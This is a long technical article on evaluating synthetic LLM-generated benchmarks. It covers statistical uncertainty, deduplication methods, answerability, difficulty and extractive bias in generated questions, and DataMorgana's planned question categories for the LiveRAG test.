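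Clustered standard errors are less reliable when a test is small. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should at every sample size. A company with 100 generated questions from 15 passages should probably use such a model, or at least treat small differences with suspicion.

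### When repetition changes the score itself

The calculations so far assume that repeated questions are about as hard as the rest. In that case, repetition makes the score less precise but does not bias it. If the repeated questions are unusually easy or hard, repetition also biases the score, and even a correct standard error does not measure that bias.

Suppose a test should give equal weight to 100 tasks, 20 of which are classic puzzles. The generators write each puzzle five times and every other task once, so the set has 180 questions. System A is better at the puzzles, and system B is better at the other tasks.

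| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 20 puzzles | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the other 80 tasks | 70% | 76% |
| Score with one question per task | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| Score with repeated puzzles | 83.9% | 78.2% |

The repeats raise both scores and reverse the ranking. Generating more questions in the same way would narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values. Keeping one question per task would remove the bias, but the scores would be less precise because they would be based on fewer questions.

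Duplicates can favour some models even when every model answers the same questions, because they give extra weight to one kind of question and, as the table shows, models can benefit differently from that weight. Margalit and colleagues argue that duplication favours no model in their study because all twelve answered the same questions, but that does not rule out this effect. The repeated tasks in Agents-as-Peers were mostly well-known puzzles, trivia and everyday instructions, so they may depend more on memory than the remaining questions do. The group released its labels, so anyone can recompute the ranking on the 346 distinct tasks.

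Extra weight is justified if users ask some questions more often, but the number of generators that wrote a question is poor evidence of that, as with YourBench's cluster weights.

### What each detection method catches

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program removes differences such as capitalization and spacing, then looks for identical questions. In the Agents-as-Peers set, this would find 22 of the 74 repeats, or 30%. It would probably do no better on other sets written by several models, since different models' answers are very similar in meaning but much less similar in wording, according to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026).

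Word-level MinHash allows for small changes in wording. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two questions, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A program assigns every word a random number and finds the smallest number among each question's words. The probability that two questions have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program estimates this similarity by repeating the process with many sets of random numbers, and it can use the stored results to find likely matches without comparing every pair.

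*NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this method with a threshold of 0.55 on a training set of 2.8 million generated questions, to remove questions with "the same core reasoning task but different prompts". Word overlap can identify such questions only when the prompts share most of their words. The two near-duplicates about the ferry's capacity share 6 of their 24 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.25 and the method would keep both.

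Comparing embeddings can identify a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, if the similarity threshold is low enough. *SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025) used SemHash, a tool that compares embeddings, on generated mathematics problems, also intended for training. At a threshold of 0.99, SemHash removed 1,293 of 17,578 problems (7.3%). A threshold that high mainly finds almost identical questions, so the true share of repeats was probably higher.

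A separate check for overlap with the group's evaluation benchmarks removed only four problems. Agents-as-Peers similarly has 74 internal repeats but only one question copied word for word from the three public benchmarks that the group checked. A generated set can therefore contain repeated questions even when it overlaps little with existing tests.

The thresholds of 0.55 and 0.99 are on different scales, so comparing them does not show which method is stricter. They also come from training sets, where errors matter less than in a test. Benchmark developers have used embedding thresholds of around 0.90. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which generates questions about brain scans in multiple sclerosis, applies that threshold only to questions that combine several sources and compares the text of the rest. A developer choosing a threshold for a new benchmark should first measure the similarity of clearly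 different questions from the same passage, for the reason that Schaeffer and colleagues give.

Comparing the answer keys of duplicate questions can reveal wrong answers. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) audits TMMLU+, a multiple-choice test in Traditional Chinese. A program grouped items that had the same question and the same options in any order, then compared their answer keys. It found 821 groups covering 1,720 of the 23,072 items. In one group, a chemistry question had the answer 5 in one copy and 7 in the other, so at least one key was wrong. Removing duplicates by exact match alone would have dropped one copy and might have kept the wrong answer.

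| Method | Finds | Misses | May remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identical wording | Any paraphrase | Vague questions that refer to different passages |
| Word-level MinHash | Small changes in wording | Paraphrases with few shared words | Questions that differ in one important word |
| Embeddings | Many paraphrases, depending on the threshold | Paraphrases below the threshold | Different questions on the same topic |
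| Answer keys | Same answer despite different wording | Reversed questions and long answers | Unrelated questions with the same short answer |

Answer keys work best as a second check on pairs of questions that already look similar, because thousands of unrelated questions share answers like "yes" or "2". Two descriptions of how to change a tyre will rarely match word for word, so a model or person has to compare them.

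### Why similar questions may not be duplicates

The following questions about the Kellan Point passage differ only in the year:

- Did a ferry serve Kellan Point in 2019?
- Did a ferry serve Kellan Point in 2021?

The answer to the first question is yes, but the answer to the second is no, because the operator withdrew the ferry in March 2020 and it came back in May 2022. The questions share seven of nine distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.78 and a filter with a threshold of 0.55 would remove one of them. The second question is arguably the better test item, since it requires the reader to combine two dates.

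A negation can have the same effect. The answer to "Which of the two Kellan Point boats can carry 80 people?" is the old boat, and the answer to the same question with "cannot" is the new one. The two questions have a similarity of 0.83. Comparing the answer keys would keep the filter from removing either pair as duplicates.

Margalit and colleagues found a false duplicate when they compared their questions with public benchmarks. One of their models had generated a question about who won the 2024 United States presidential election. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, includes a deliberately unanswerable question about who won the 2032 election. The pair scored 0.84 on a measure of shared words and letter sequences, above the duplicate threshold of 0.80. Only one of the five pairs that their program labelled as duplicates was a true duplicate.

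Raising the threshold to 0.99 does not always stop a filter from marking different questions as duplicates. The embedding model in SAND-Math gives each word a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists, so word order has no effect. "Is the new boat larger than the old one?" and "Is the old boat larger than the new one?" would have a similarity of 1, although their answers are opposite.

Islam and colleagues embed each question together with the text of its correct option. This should separate questions with long, different answers. It would do less to separate the two ferry questions, where "yes" or "no" is one word among nine. Comparing the answer keys separately keeps the other eight words from obscuring that difference.

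A sensible procedure is to use a fairly low embedding threshold to find candidate pairs, then have a model or person decide whether both questions ask for the same thing. Manem and colleagues did this to compare their problems with existing benchmarks, but used only the threshold to find repeats within their own set. RARE uses the same two steps to find repeated facts in different passages.

### Why the most varied questions include more faulty ones

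Removing repeats is different from choosing the questions that are furthest apart. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Question-Based Retrieval using Atomic Units for Enterprise RAG*, found a serious problem with the second approach, though they were working on a search system for company documents rather than a benchmark. A model wrote up to 15 questions about each fact in a passage, and the system retrieved passages by matching a user's query to the closest stored question.

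Storing so many questions took a lot of space, so Raina and Gales looked for a smaller, varied subset. They measured the distance between the embeddings of all questions about a passage, then deleted one question from any pair closer than a chosen limit until no such pair remained. Raising the limit left fewer questions, which were further apart. With questions from ChatGPT, keeping only 20% slightly reduced how often the system found the right passage.

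Raina and Gales checked whether questions written by Flan-T5-Small, a much weaker model, were answerable. The share of answerable questions fell sharply as the subset selected for diversity became smaller. Small random subsets also worked better for retrieval than small diverse ones when Flan-T5 models wrote the questions. Raina and Gales suggest that selecting for diversity favours obscure questions, which are more likely to be unanswerable.

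Removing repeated questions can raise the share of unanswerable ones. Suppose that generator models write 100 questions about a passage. Ninety are sound and ask about 15 facts, with six questions for each. The other ten are unanswerable, and each asks about something different that the passage does not mention. Keeping one question per topic leaves 15 sound questions and all ten unanswerable ones. The unanswerable share rises from 10% to 40%, even though the procedure deleted only repeats.

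Sound questions have close neighbours because they are limited to what the passage covers. A question about an invented detail has few neighbours, so deduplication leaves it in. If the developer then raises the distance limit, deduplication also starts to delete sound questions that are about different facts, while the questions about invented details remain.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Raina and Gales classified questions by answerability using another model, which had 83% precision and 90% recall on SQuAD 2.0. They reported the decline only for the weakest generator, and a stronger one should produce fewer bizarre questions. Generators also share some faults. For example, several might produce the same unanswerable question about why the operator withdrew the Kellan Point ferry, and removing repeats would then delete most copies of it.

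Developers should therefore check answerability before they remove repeats, then measure the share of faulty items again. YourBench uses this order, but its citation check misses many unanswerable questions. The same mechanism may help explain why Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity score in the YourBench study but lower validity than several other generators. Developers can avoid selecting outliers in this way by planning variety before generation, for example by assigning each question a type.

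## CondaQA and DROP rewritten by a language model: valid questions that are too easy

Questions can be answerable and free of repeats but still make a poor test because every system gets most of them right. To look for this problem, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) recreate two human-written reading datasets. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. They then ran five models on the human-written and generated versions.

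### Answering by matching words

CondaQA and DROP are meant to defeat a shortcut that worked well on the original SQuAD. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes the shortcut as choosing a span of text that is the right type of answer and is close to many of the question's words. For example, one SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The text names three buildings, each followed by its dates, so a program only has to find the dates next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

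The shortcut would also answer the question about how many passengers the Kellan Point ferry carried in 2019, because 41,000 is the only number near "passengers" and "2019". It would fail on the question about how many fewer people the new ferry holds, because the number closest to "people" is 60 and the answer is 35.

To measure how much the shortcut helps, Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple network and marked every passage word that also occurred in the question. The marker raised F1 on SQuAD from 58.2 to 71.8. Their finished system, FastQA, reached 77.1, against 77.9 for the best system from another group. They inspected 50 of FastQA's correct answers and found that the shortcut was enough for about 44. FastQA may still have used other information, but a high score is weak evidence of deeper reading when matching words works this well.

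### What a good question requires

A CondaQA question has to ask about an implication of something the passage negates. In one passage, a fire destroyed nearly all of Parsons' possessions "with the exception of a guitar and a prized Jaguar automobile". The question "Was Parsons' Jaguar car destroyed in the fire?" is invalid because the passage answers it almost directly. "Was Parsons able to use his Jaguar car after the fire?" is valid because the reader has to infer that a car that escaped the fire can still be driven.

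Each question comes with four versions of its passage: the original and three edits.

- A *paraphrase edit* expresses the negation in other words.
- A *scope edit* changes what the negation covers, for example so that only the car survives.
- An *affirmative edit* removes the negation, so that the guitar and the car both burn.

Parsons could use the guitar after the fire in the original passage and the paraphrase, but not in the other two passages. A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers correctly for all four, which is hard to do by guessing.

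DROP questions require counting, sorting, comparing or arithmetic. One passage lists auction prices for paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat, including $14.6 million in 2007 and $13,522,500 in 2008. A question asks for the difference between these two prices, $1,077,500. A *compositional edit* adds a step by asking how much the 2016 price of $57.3 million exceeds the other two combined, $29,177,500. Neither answer appears in the passage, so a system cannot copy it.

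### Six rounds of prompting

Gill and colleagues began with the instructions that the datasets' creators had given to crowdworkers, then wrote new prompts. From the first filtering round on, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, separate model calls checked them, and the researchers kept the first question that passed every filter. In each round, one researcher judged 16 questions.

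| Dataset | Change in this round | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA | Crowdworker instructions for questions and edits together | 3 of 16 |
| CondaQA | Crowdworker instructions for questions alone | 4 of 16 |
| CondaQA | New prompt | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |
| CondaQA | Filters against questions that miss the negation, ask for a stated fact or have the wrong type of answer | 11 of 16 |
| CondaQA | Filter against questions that restate the negation | 13 of 16 |
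| CondaQA | Examples of kinds of reasoning | 6 of 16 |
| DROP | Crowdworker instructions | 10 of 16 |
| DROP | New prompt | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| DROP | Filter against questions that are simple or need only one part of the passage | 5 of 16 |
| DROP | Filters against several questions joined into one and wrong types of answer | 7 of 16 |
| DROP | Examples of nine kinds of reasoning | 12 of 16 |
| DROP | Filter against questions that need outside knowledge, such as a player's statistics | 16 of 16 |

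For the final check, the same researcher judged a larger sample from the best version of each dataset. In this sample, 83 of 114 CondaQA questions (72.8%) and 102 of 115 DROP questions (88.7%) were valid.

Examples of reasoning helped a lot on DROP but reversed most of the gains on CondaQA, so a prompt that works for one kind of question may not work for another. Gill and colleagues also conclude that instructions written for people make poor prompts. The CondaQA results fit this, but on DROP the crowdworker instructions did better than the first three versions of the new prompt. Adding the filters to the crowdworker instructions might have worked just as well.

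The fall from 100% to 88.7% on DROP shows the risk of relying on small samples. If the true validity rate was 88.7%, a sample of 16 would contain no invalid questions about 15% of the time. The researchers also revised the prompt until the small sample looked good, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. Validity for the compositional edit prompt also fell, from 81% of 16 questions to 65% of 100. A developer who tunes a prompt on a small sample should estimate its validity on fresh questions.

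### What researchers preferred

Gill and colleagues next asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to compare generated items with human-written ones. The participants saw 63 pairs of questions and 125 pairs of edits in random order. They chose the item from each pair that better met the dataset's definition and marked any that were invalid.

| Type of item | Generated items judged valid | Human items judged valid |
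|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP questions | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP compositional edits | 78.1% | 84.4% |

The researchers report that participants generally preferred the generated edits, and suggest that these were simpler and closer to the definitions, while crowdworkers took more liberties. The preference was slight. Over all 188 comparisons, participants preferred the generated item roughly 56 times and the human one 50 times, and the rest were ties. The gap is larger among generated items that both the participant and the researcher considered valid, but this comparison excludes invalid generated items and still includes invalid human ones.

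The validity figures of 72.8% and 88.7% are uncertain because they reflect one person's reading of the criteria. Calculated from the published percentages, the participants and the researcher gave the same verdict on 17 of 31 generated CondaQA questions and 23 of 32 generated DROP questions. That is about as much agreement as chance would produce, given how often each said "valid". Another expert might therefore reject quite different questions.

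### How five models scored

Before testing the models, Gill and colleagues removed ambiguous generated questions. Three people answered each question, and it was kept if at least two agreed. This left 59 CondaQA questions on the original passages, 44 with agreement on all four passages, and 66 DROP questions. The human-written questions came from the same passages. In the table, "consistent" is the share of CondaQA questions that a model answered correctly for all four passages.

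| Model | CondaQA accuracy: human / generated | CondaQA consistent: human / generated | DROP F1: human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

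All five models scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions but gained no more than the others, so its authorship doesn't explain the difference. However, consistency on CondaQA rose for only three models, and fell by 15 points for Llama and about 1 for Qwen.

The models ranked in the same order by F1 on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, Llama went from the most consistent model to the least, and the rank correlation for consistency was −0.36. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

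The CondaQA data don't support a conclusion that strong. One question changes a score by about two percentage points, and the ranking depends on how the researchers ran the test. In the main experiment, a model saw all four passages in one chat. When they used a separate chat for each passage, Llama's consistency on the human questions fell from 51.2% to 27.9%, and the rank correlation rose to 0.62.

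The rerun suggests that the generated questions separate models less well. The five models' accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 83.1% on the human questions, but only from 79.7% to 83.1% on the generated ones, or from 47 to 49 correct answers out of 59. The range also narrowed in the main experiment, though by less. A difference of two questions is too small to rank the models, even if the questions are valid.

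### Why the generated questions may be easier

One CondaQA passage describes Sigma Octantis, the south pole star, which lies more than a degree from the pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. The generated question is whether navigators could rely on it under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. Both concern an implication of the star's dimness, but the answer to the generated question is no for almost any star, so a model can answer it without the passage.

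For a DROP passage about an American football game, a person wrote the question "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" The reader has to put the touchdowns in order, find two distances and subtract. GPT-4 Turbo generated the question "How many touchdowns did Kevin Smith score in total during this game?" The passage describes Smith's last touchdown as "his second of the game", so a model can answer this apparent counting question without counting.

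In a published pair about another game, however, the generated question is probably harder. The person asked for the longest field goal, while GPT-4 Turbo asked for the difference between two field goals. Human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and generated ones 18, which Gill and colleagues take as partial evidence of a difference in creativity. Length is a weak sign of difficulty, since a long question can just give more context.

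### How much of the gap comes from the comparison

The human DROP questions in the experiment were unusually hard. Gill and colleagues used only those for which an earlier project had written compositional edits. After noticing the low scores, they tested GPT-4o on 1,000 other human DROP questions, where its F1 was 83.1, compared with 61.7 in the experiment. They also report scores for two of the other models on all the human questions that the earlier project had edited.

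| Model | Human DROP questions in the comparison | Larger human DROP set | Generated DROP questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 83.1 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 70.9 | 74.6 |

Against the larger sets, the advantage of the generated questions shrinks from 17–24 points to 2–7. This comparison is also imperfect because the larger sets use different passages, but it suggests that a gap of 20 points is probably not typical of DROP.

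The human questions had also been filtered for difficulty, unlike the generated ones. DROP kept only questions that BiDAF, a question-answering model from 2017, failed to answer. The generated questions had instead passed an agreement check, which removes unclear questions and probably some hard ones. Faults in the human answer keys could add to the gap, since Vendrow and colleagues removed 41 questions when they cleaned a sample of 250 from DROP. At that fault rate, a model that answers 90% of sound questions correctly would score about 75% if it never matched a faulty key.

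The touchdown question met the criteria and was still easy, so validity and difficulty are separate properties. It is less certain that generated questions are usually easier, because Gill and colleagues studied only one generator and two datasets. They say that their step-by-step prompts may have improved validity but reduced difficulty. Their filters check for required features, not for how often models fail, so the process does not favour hard valid questions over easy ones.

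Newer generators may do better. For *CHIMERA* (2026), a project on synthetic training data, two judge models ranked mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro against problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard human-written test. On average, both judges ranked the generated problems higher for clarity, sound construction and depth of reasoning. This evidence is closer to the preference study than to the model tests, since a judge can rank a problem highly even if solvers find it easy. Measuring how often models solve each set would show which is harder.

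### Where in a document the questions come from

Generators may also make questions easy by drawing on the most prominent parts of a document. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, tested this because they wanted security questions that attackers could not predict. They had ChatGPT-4 and Llama 3.3 write 20 questions on each of three documents, divided each document into four equal parts, and counted the questions from each part. Both models drew more questions from the beginning and the end. Their remedy is to split the document first and ask for the same number of questions from each part. YourBench and most other passage-based generators already do something close to this.

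The study covers only three documents and measures only which part of a document each question is about. Position doesn't show whether a question requires inference or copies a sentence, because either kind can be about the first paragraph or the middle.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that language models and human peer reviewers wrote about research papers. It defines *first-page bias* as the share of a question's words that come from the first page of the reviewed paper. Annotators rated each question's *effort* as 0 or 1, with 0 for questions that a reader could answer by quoting the paper or repeating surface details.

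| Source of questions | First-page bias | Share rated as needing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 28% | 54% |
| o3 | 17% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55% | 2% |

First-page bias was high in Qwen but not in the two stronger models, which relied on the first page slightly less than people did. The measure mixes position with vocabulary, because a question about an experiment on page eight will contain first-page words if it names the method from the paper's title.

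The effort rating is a more direct measure of extractive bias because it measures whether a reader could quote the answer from the text. All three models did worse on it than the reviewers. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest first-page bias but still wrote fewer questions that needed effort than the reviewers did, so spreading questions over a document does not by itself make them less extractive. As a test of how well the models write benchmark questions, the comparison is somewhat unfair, because reviewers often ask about things a paper leaves out. Such questions may need a lot of thought but have no answer in the text.

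Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, compared generated and human questions on six dimensions, including length, type and coverage of the text. According to The Decoder's *LLM generated questions differ from human questions study finds*, about 44% of the generated questions asked for a detailed explanation, and the generated questions were spread more evenly over the text than the human ones, which favoured early material. The more even spread points the opposite way from Chan and Chan's result but does not strictly contradict it, because they had no human questions for comparison. A generator can favour the start and end of a document and still cover it more evenly than people do.

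*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports an even clearer exception on SQuAD, where the human questions were extractive and the generated ones called for answers in the model's own words. Extractive bias therefore depends on the generator, the prompt and the human questions used for comparison.

### Human questions in pdfQA

In *pdfQA*, Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026) compared generated and human questions on a larger scale. GPT-4.1 wrote 7,655 questions about financial reports, research papers, books and sustainability reports. The 22,866 human questions came from nine existing datasets. After a quality filter, the researchers gave each question and its whole document to GPT-4o-mini and discarded the question if the model answered it fully. They then tested five open models on the remaining questions.

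The human questions were harder for every model. On a scale from 1 to 5, gpt-oss-120b averaged 3.30 on them and 4.40 on the generated ones, and Llama 3 8B averaged 2.91 and 3.50. The difficulty filter had already changed both sets, which limits how far these scores support Gill and colleagues. Before the filter, the human questions were easier for GPT-4o-mini, which fully answered 79% of those that reached it and 67% of the generated ones.

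Several differences between the sets could explain the reversal:

- About two thirds of the remaining human questions came from one dataset, Tat-QA, which covers financial tables and text.
- The open models could not read the longest documents. Removing these cut the generated set from 1,982 questions to 970, but the human set only from 2,041 to 1,824. Since models did worse on longer documents, the generated set probably lost more of its hard questions.
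- For the generated questions, GPT-4o-mini read a clean source file. The human datasets had no such files, so the filter probably kept some questions that were hard only because the program had garbled a table when it extracted text from the PDF. The open models then had to work from extracted text too.

The pdfQA result is therefore evidence about two filtered collections, not about how hard people's questions are in general. It also measures how easy questions are, which is different from extractive bias, because a question whose answer can be copied from the source can still be difficult if that answer is in a large table.

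*pdfQA* has a more direct measure for the generated questions. The prompt asked for either a question that a reader could answer by repeating or summarising the text, or one that needed reasoning. Models scored lower on the reasoning questions, but only by 0.16 points for gpt-oss-120b and 0.28 for Llama 3 8B. The labels record which type the prompt requested, and GPT-4.1 may not always have complied. The difficulty filter had also removed the easiest questions of both types, which would narrow the gap.

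Difficulty filters can raise the share of faulty questions, which may not show in the first results. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining generated questions and found 88% entirely correct. If GPT-4o-mini never matched a faulty answer key, the filter would keep every faulty question while discarding two thirds of the others. A fault rate of about 4% before the filter would then become 12% after it. A round-trip check has the opposite effect, because it loses hard questions when it compares answers. A developer who uses a difficulty filter should check the answer keys again afterwards.

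### Measuring extractive bias directly

Developers can measure extractive bias without running any of the systems they want to compare. The simplest measure is word overlap. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) uses a version of it to compare pairs of documents, and it adapts easily to a question *Q* and a sentence *S* from the source passage:

overlap = |*Q* ∩ *S*| / |*Q*|

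Here |*Q*| is the number of different words in the question, and |*Q* ∩ *S*| is the number that also occur in the sentence. It makes sense to leave out common words such as "the" and "how", treat forms like "carry" and "carried" as the same word, and take the highest value over all sentences. Jaccard similarity is less suitable for comparing a question with a whole passage, because a long passage lowers it however the question is worded.

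All seven content words in the ferry question about passengers in 2019 occur in the passage's first sentence, so its overlap is 100%. The question about how many fewer people the new ferry holds has eight content words, and the best-matching sentence contains four of them, so its overlap is 50%. Its overlap with the whole passage would be 75%, so comparing against single sentences separates the two questions better.

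Low word overlap between a question and its passage isn't always desirable. A RAG question about the Kellan Point ferry has to name the ferry so that a system can find the right passage. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an extreme case of low overlap, the NoLiMa test, which avoids shared wording between the question and the relevant sentence. For example, the text might state that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A reader can't answer this from the text alone, because they need to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

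NoLiMa is hard for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.7% on it with texts of about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), compared with 86.4% on another question-answering task of that length. The two tasks differ in more than wording, so the gap doesn't measure how much word matching helps. Developers can reduce overlap less drastically by telling the generator to reword the document, but the question "What was the ferry's ridership in 2019?" is still extractive because its answer, 41,000, appears in the document.

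A program can check for copied answers by searching the passage for each answer key. It would find 41,000 but not 35. The share of keys that appear verbatim is the most literal measure of extractive questions, but it errs in both directions. It misses "The ferry carried 41,000 passengers" because the generator put the copied number in a new sentence. It also counts 95 as copied when the question asks for the capacity of the larger boat, even though the reader has to compare two numbers to answer. Shortening each key to its essential words fixes most of the misses. Yes-or-no questions need a separate count.

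A developer can find how many sentences a question needs by giving a model one sentence at a time, then pairs, until its answer matches the answer key. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole documents by discarding questions that can be answered from a single document. The number of sentences measures how spread out the evidence is, but not how much reasoning the question takes. For example, the sound ferry question needs little more than the one sentence that gives both capacities, but the reader still has to subtract.

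The *pdfQA* scores are another reason not to treat this count as a measure of difficulty. All five models did better on generated questions that drew on more passages than the median, although Schimanski and colleagues describe the opposite in their text. Questions with long answers may explain this result, because they probably drew on more passages and gpt-oss-120b scored highest on them.

A simple system can test whether the shortcut works. The most basic program by Weissenborn and colleagues used the type of answer and nearby question words, and largely ignored word order. It gave exactly the right answer to 43.8% of questions in SQuAD and 25.8% in NewsQA, a dataset based on news stories. If such a program does well on a generated set, the questions are too easy to solve by matching, regardless of the instructions in the generator's prompt.

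None of these measures has a single correct value, because extractive bias means an excess of extractive questions, and how many are too many depends on what users ask. All the answers in the original SQuAD are spans of the passage, while a maintenance engineer may mostly ask questions that combine several pages of a manual. A developer can apply the measures to a few dozen questions real users have asked about the same documents and compare the results with those for the generated set. Without such questions, the developer has to decide in advance what share of the test questions should be extractive.

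## DataMorgana and the LiveRAG benchmark: planned variety and item statistics

DataMorgana, a tool from the Technology Innovation Institute, produces the mix of questions a developer wants by giving the generator model a different set of instructions for each question. In 2025 the institute used it to write the test for LiveRAG, a competition between RAG systems. The institute later released the 895 questions with statistics on how the competing systems answered them, which offer another way to look for faulty questions.

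### Choosing the mix in advance

Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* that a model given the same prompt for every document keeps asking the same few kinds of question. With DataMorgana, a developer describes categories of questions and users in plain language and can give each category a probability. The general-purpose settings have five groups of categories.

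| Group | Options |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Short fact; open-ended |
| Premise | None; a brief remark about the asker's situation |
| Phrasing | Short natural question; long natural question; short search query; long search query |
| Wording | Similar to the document; distant from the document |
| Asker | Expert; novice |

There are 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations. For a collection of medical papers, the group replaced the expert and novice with a patient, a doctor, a clinical researcher and a public health authority.

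1. The program draws one option from each group according to the probabilities.
2. It draws a document from the collection.
3. It puts the document and the descriptions of the chosen options into a prompt, and the model writes three question-answer pairs.
4. A filter checks that each pair makes sense without the document, fits the chosen categories and has an answer that is faithful to the document. If several pairs pass, the program picks one at random.

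In the later paper *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a single question-answer pair. The paper lists no filtering step. Instead, the prompt requires that the question be answerable from the document alone.

Some combinations make little sense. For example, a search query of fewer than seven keywords has no room for a remark about the asker. The first release did not check for such conflicts. The final mix can also differ from the planned one if the filter rejects some combinations more often than others. The program could prevent this by retrying the same combination with another document.

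### Similar and distant wording

Suppose the program draws categories that call for a long, natural question from a novice, with no premise and a short fact as the answer, and then draws the passage about the Kellan Point ferry. If the wording should be similar to the document's, the model might write "How many passengers did the harbour ferry at Kellan Point carry in 2019?" If it should be distant, the model might write "How many people used the boat service to Kellan Point in 2019?"

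The similar version is the earlier example of copied wording, and its word overlap is 100%. The distant version has an overlap of 43%, because only three of its seven content words occur in the sentence that holds the answer, but it is still extractive. To get the question about the difference in capacity, the developer would need to add a category for questions that require inference.

The distant setting calls for terms "completely different" from those in the document. A model that followed this literally would have to leave out even Kellan Point and 2019. Filice and colleagues' own example keeps the name but is less precise than the document. The document gives the Amazon River's average discharge in cubic metres per second. The distant question is how much water runs through the Amazon, and it does not specify an average or a period of time.

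*Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the setting can affect a score. The team generated 200 questions with DataMorgana to develop their LiveRAG entry and measured the cosine similarity between their system's answers and the answer keys.

| Wording | Questions | Similarity to the key | Share the system declined to answer |
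|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the document | 106 | 0.762 | 9.4% |
| Distant from the document | 94 | 0.562 | 25.5% |

The average over all 200 questions was 0.668. With only similar questions it would have been 0.762, slightly higher than the 0.754 that Fensore and colleagues achieved on the full set by adding a slow model to reorder the retrieved passages. The developer's choice of wording can therefore change a score as much as a major improvement to the system. Some of the gap may come from vague questions in the distant group, since they did not check the two groups for faults separately.

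### How varied the questions were

Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana with three other generators, running all four on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first used the same plain prompt for every document. The second, Know Your RAG, breaks a document into statements and builds different types of question from them. The third, DeepEval, writes a question and then rewrites it in one of seven ways, chosen at random.

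They measured three kinds of diversity. For lexical diversity, which concerns wording, the main measure was

n-gram diversity = Σ (distinct *n*-word sequences / all *n*-word sequences), for *n* = 1 to 4

The highest possible value is 4. For "When did the ferry close?" and "When did the ferry reopen?", the four fractions are 6/10, 5/8, 4/6 and 3/4, which add up to 2.64. A second lexical measure, self-repetition, is the proportion of questions that share a four-word sequence with another question. It is 1 for this pair because both questions contain "when did the ferry".

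To measure syntactic diversity, a program replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compresses the result. The compression ratio is the size before compression divided by the size after, so a high ratio indicates repetitive sentence patterns. The measure of semantic diversity, or variety in meaning, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of questions.

The group used 147 coronavirus research articles, for which biomedical experts had written 2,019 questions, and Wikipedia passages that answer real Google searches. Each cell below gives the coronavirus result first and the Wikipedia result second.

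| Source of questions | N-gram diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-repetition (lower is more varied) | Part-of-speech compression (lower is more varied) | Average similarity (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.52 / 2.66 | 0.92 / 0.53 | 7.86 / 5.82 | 0.301 / 0.068 |
| Know Your RAG | 2.36 / 2.98 | 0.61 / 0.14 | 6.27 / 5.86 | 0.265 / 0.074 |
| DeepEval | 2.42 / 2.88 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 5.89 / 5.63 | 0.251 / 0.067 |
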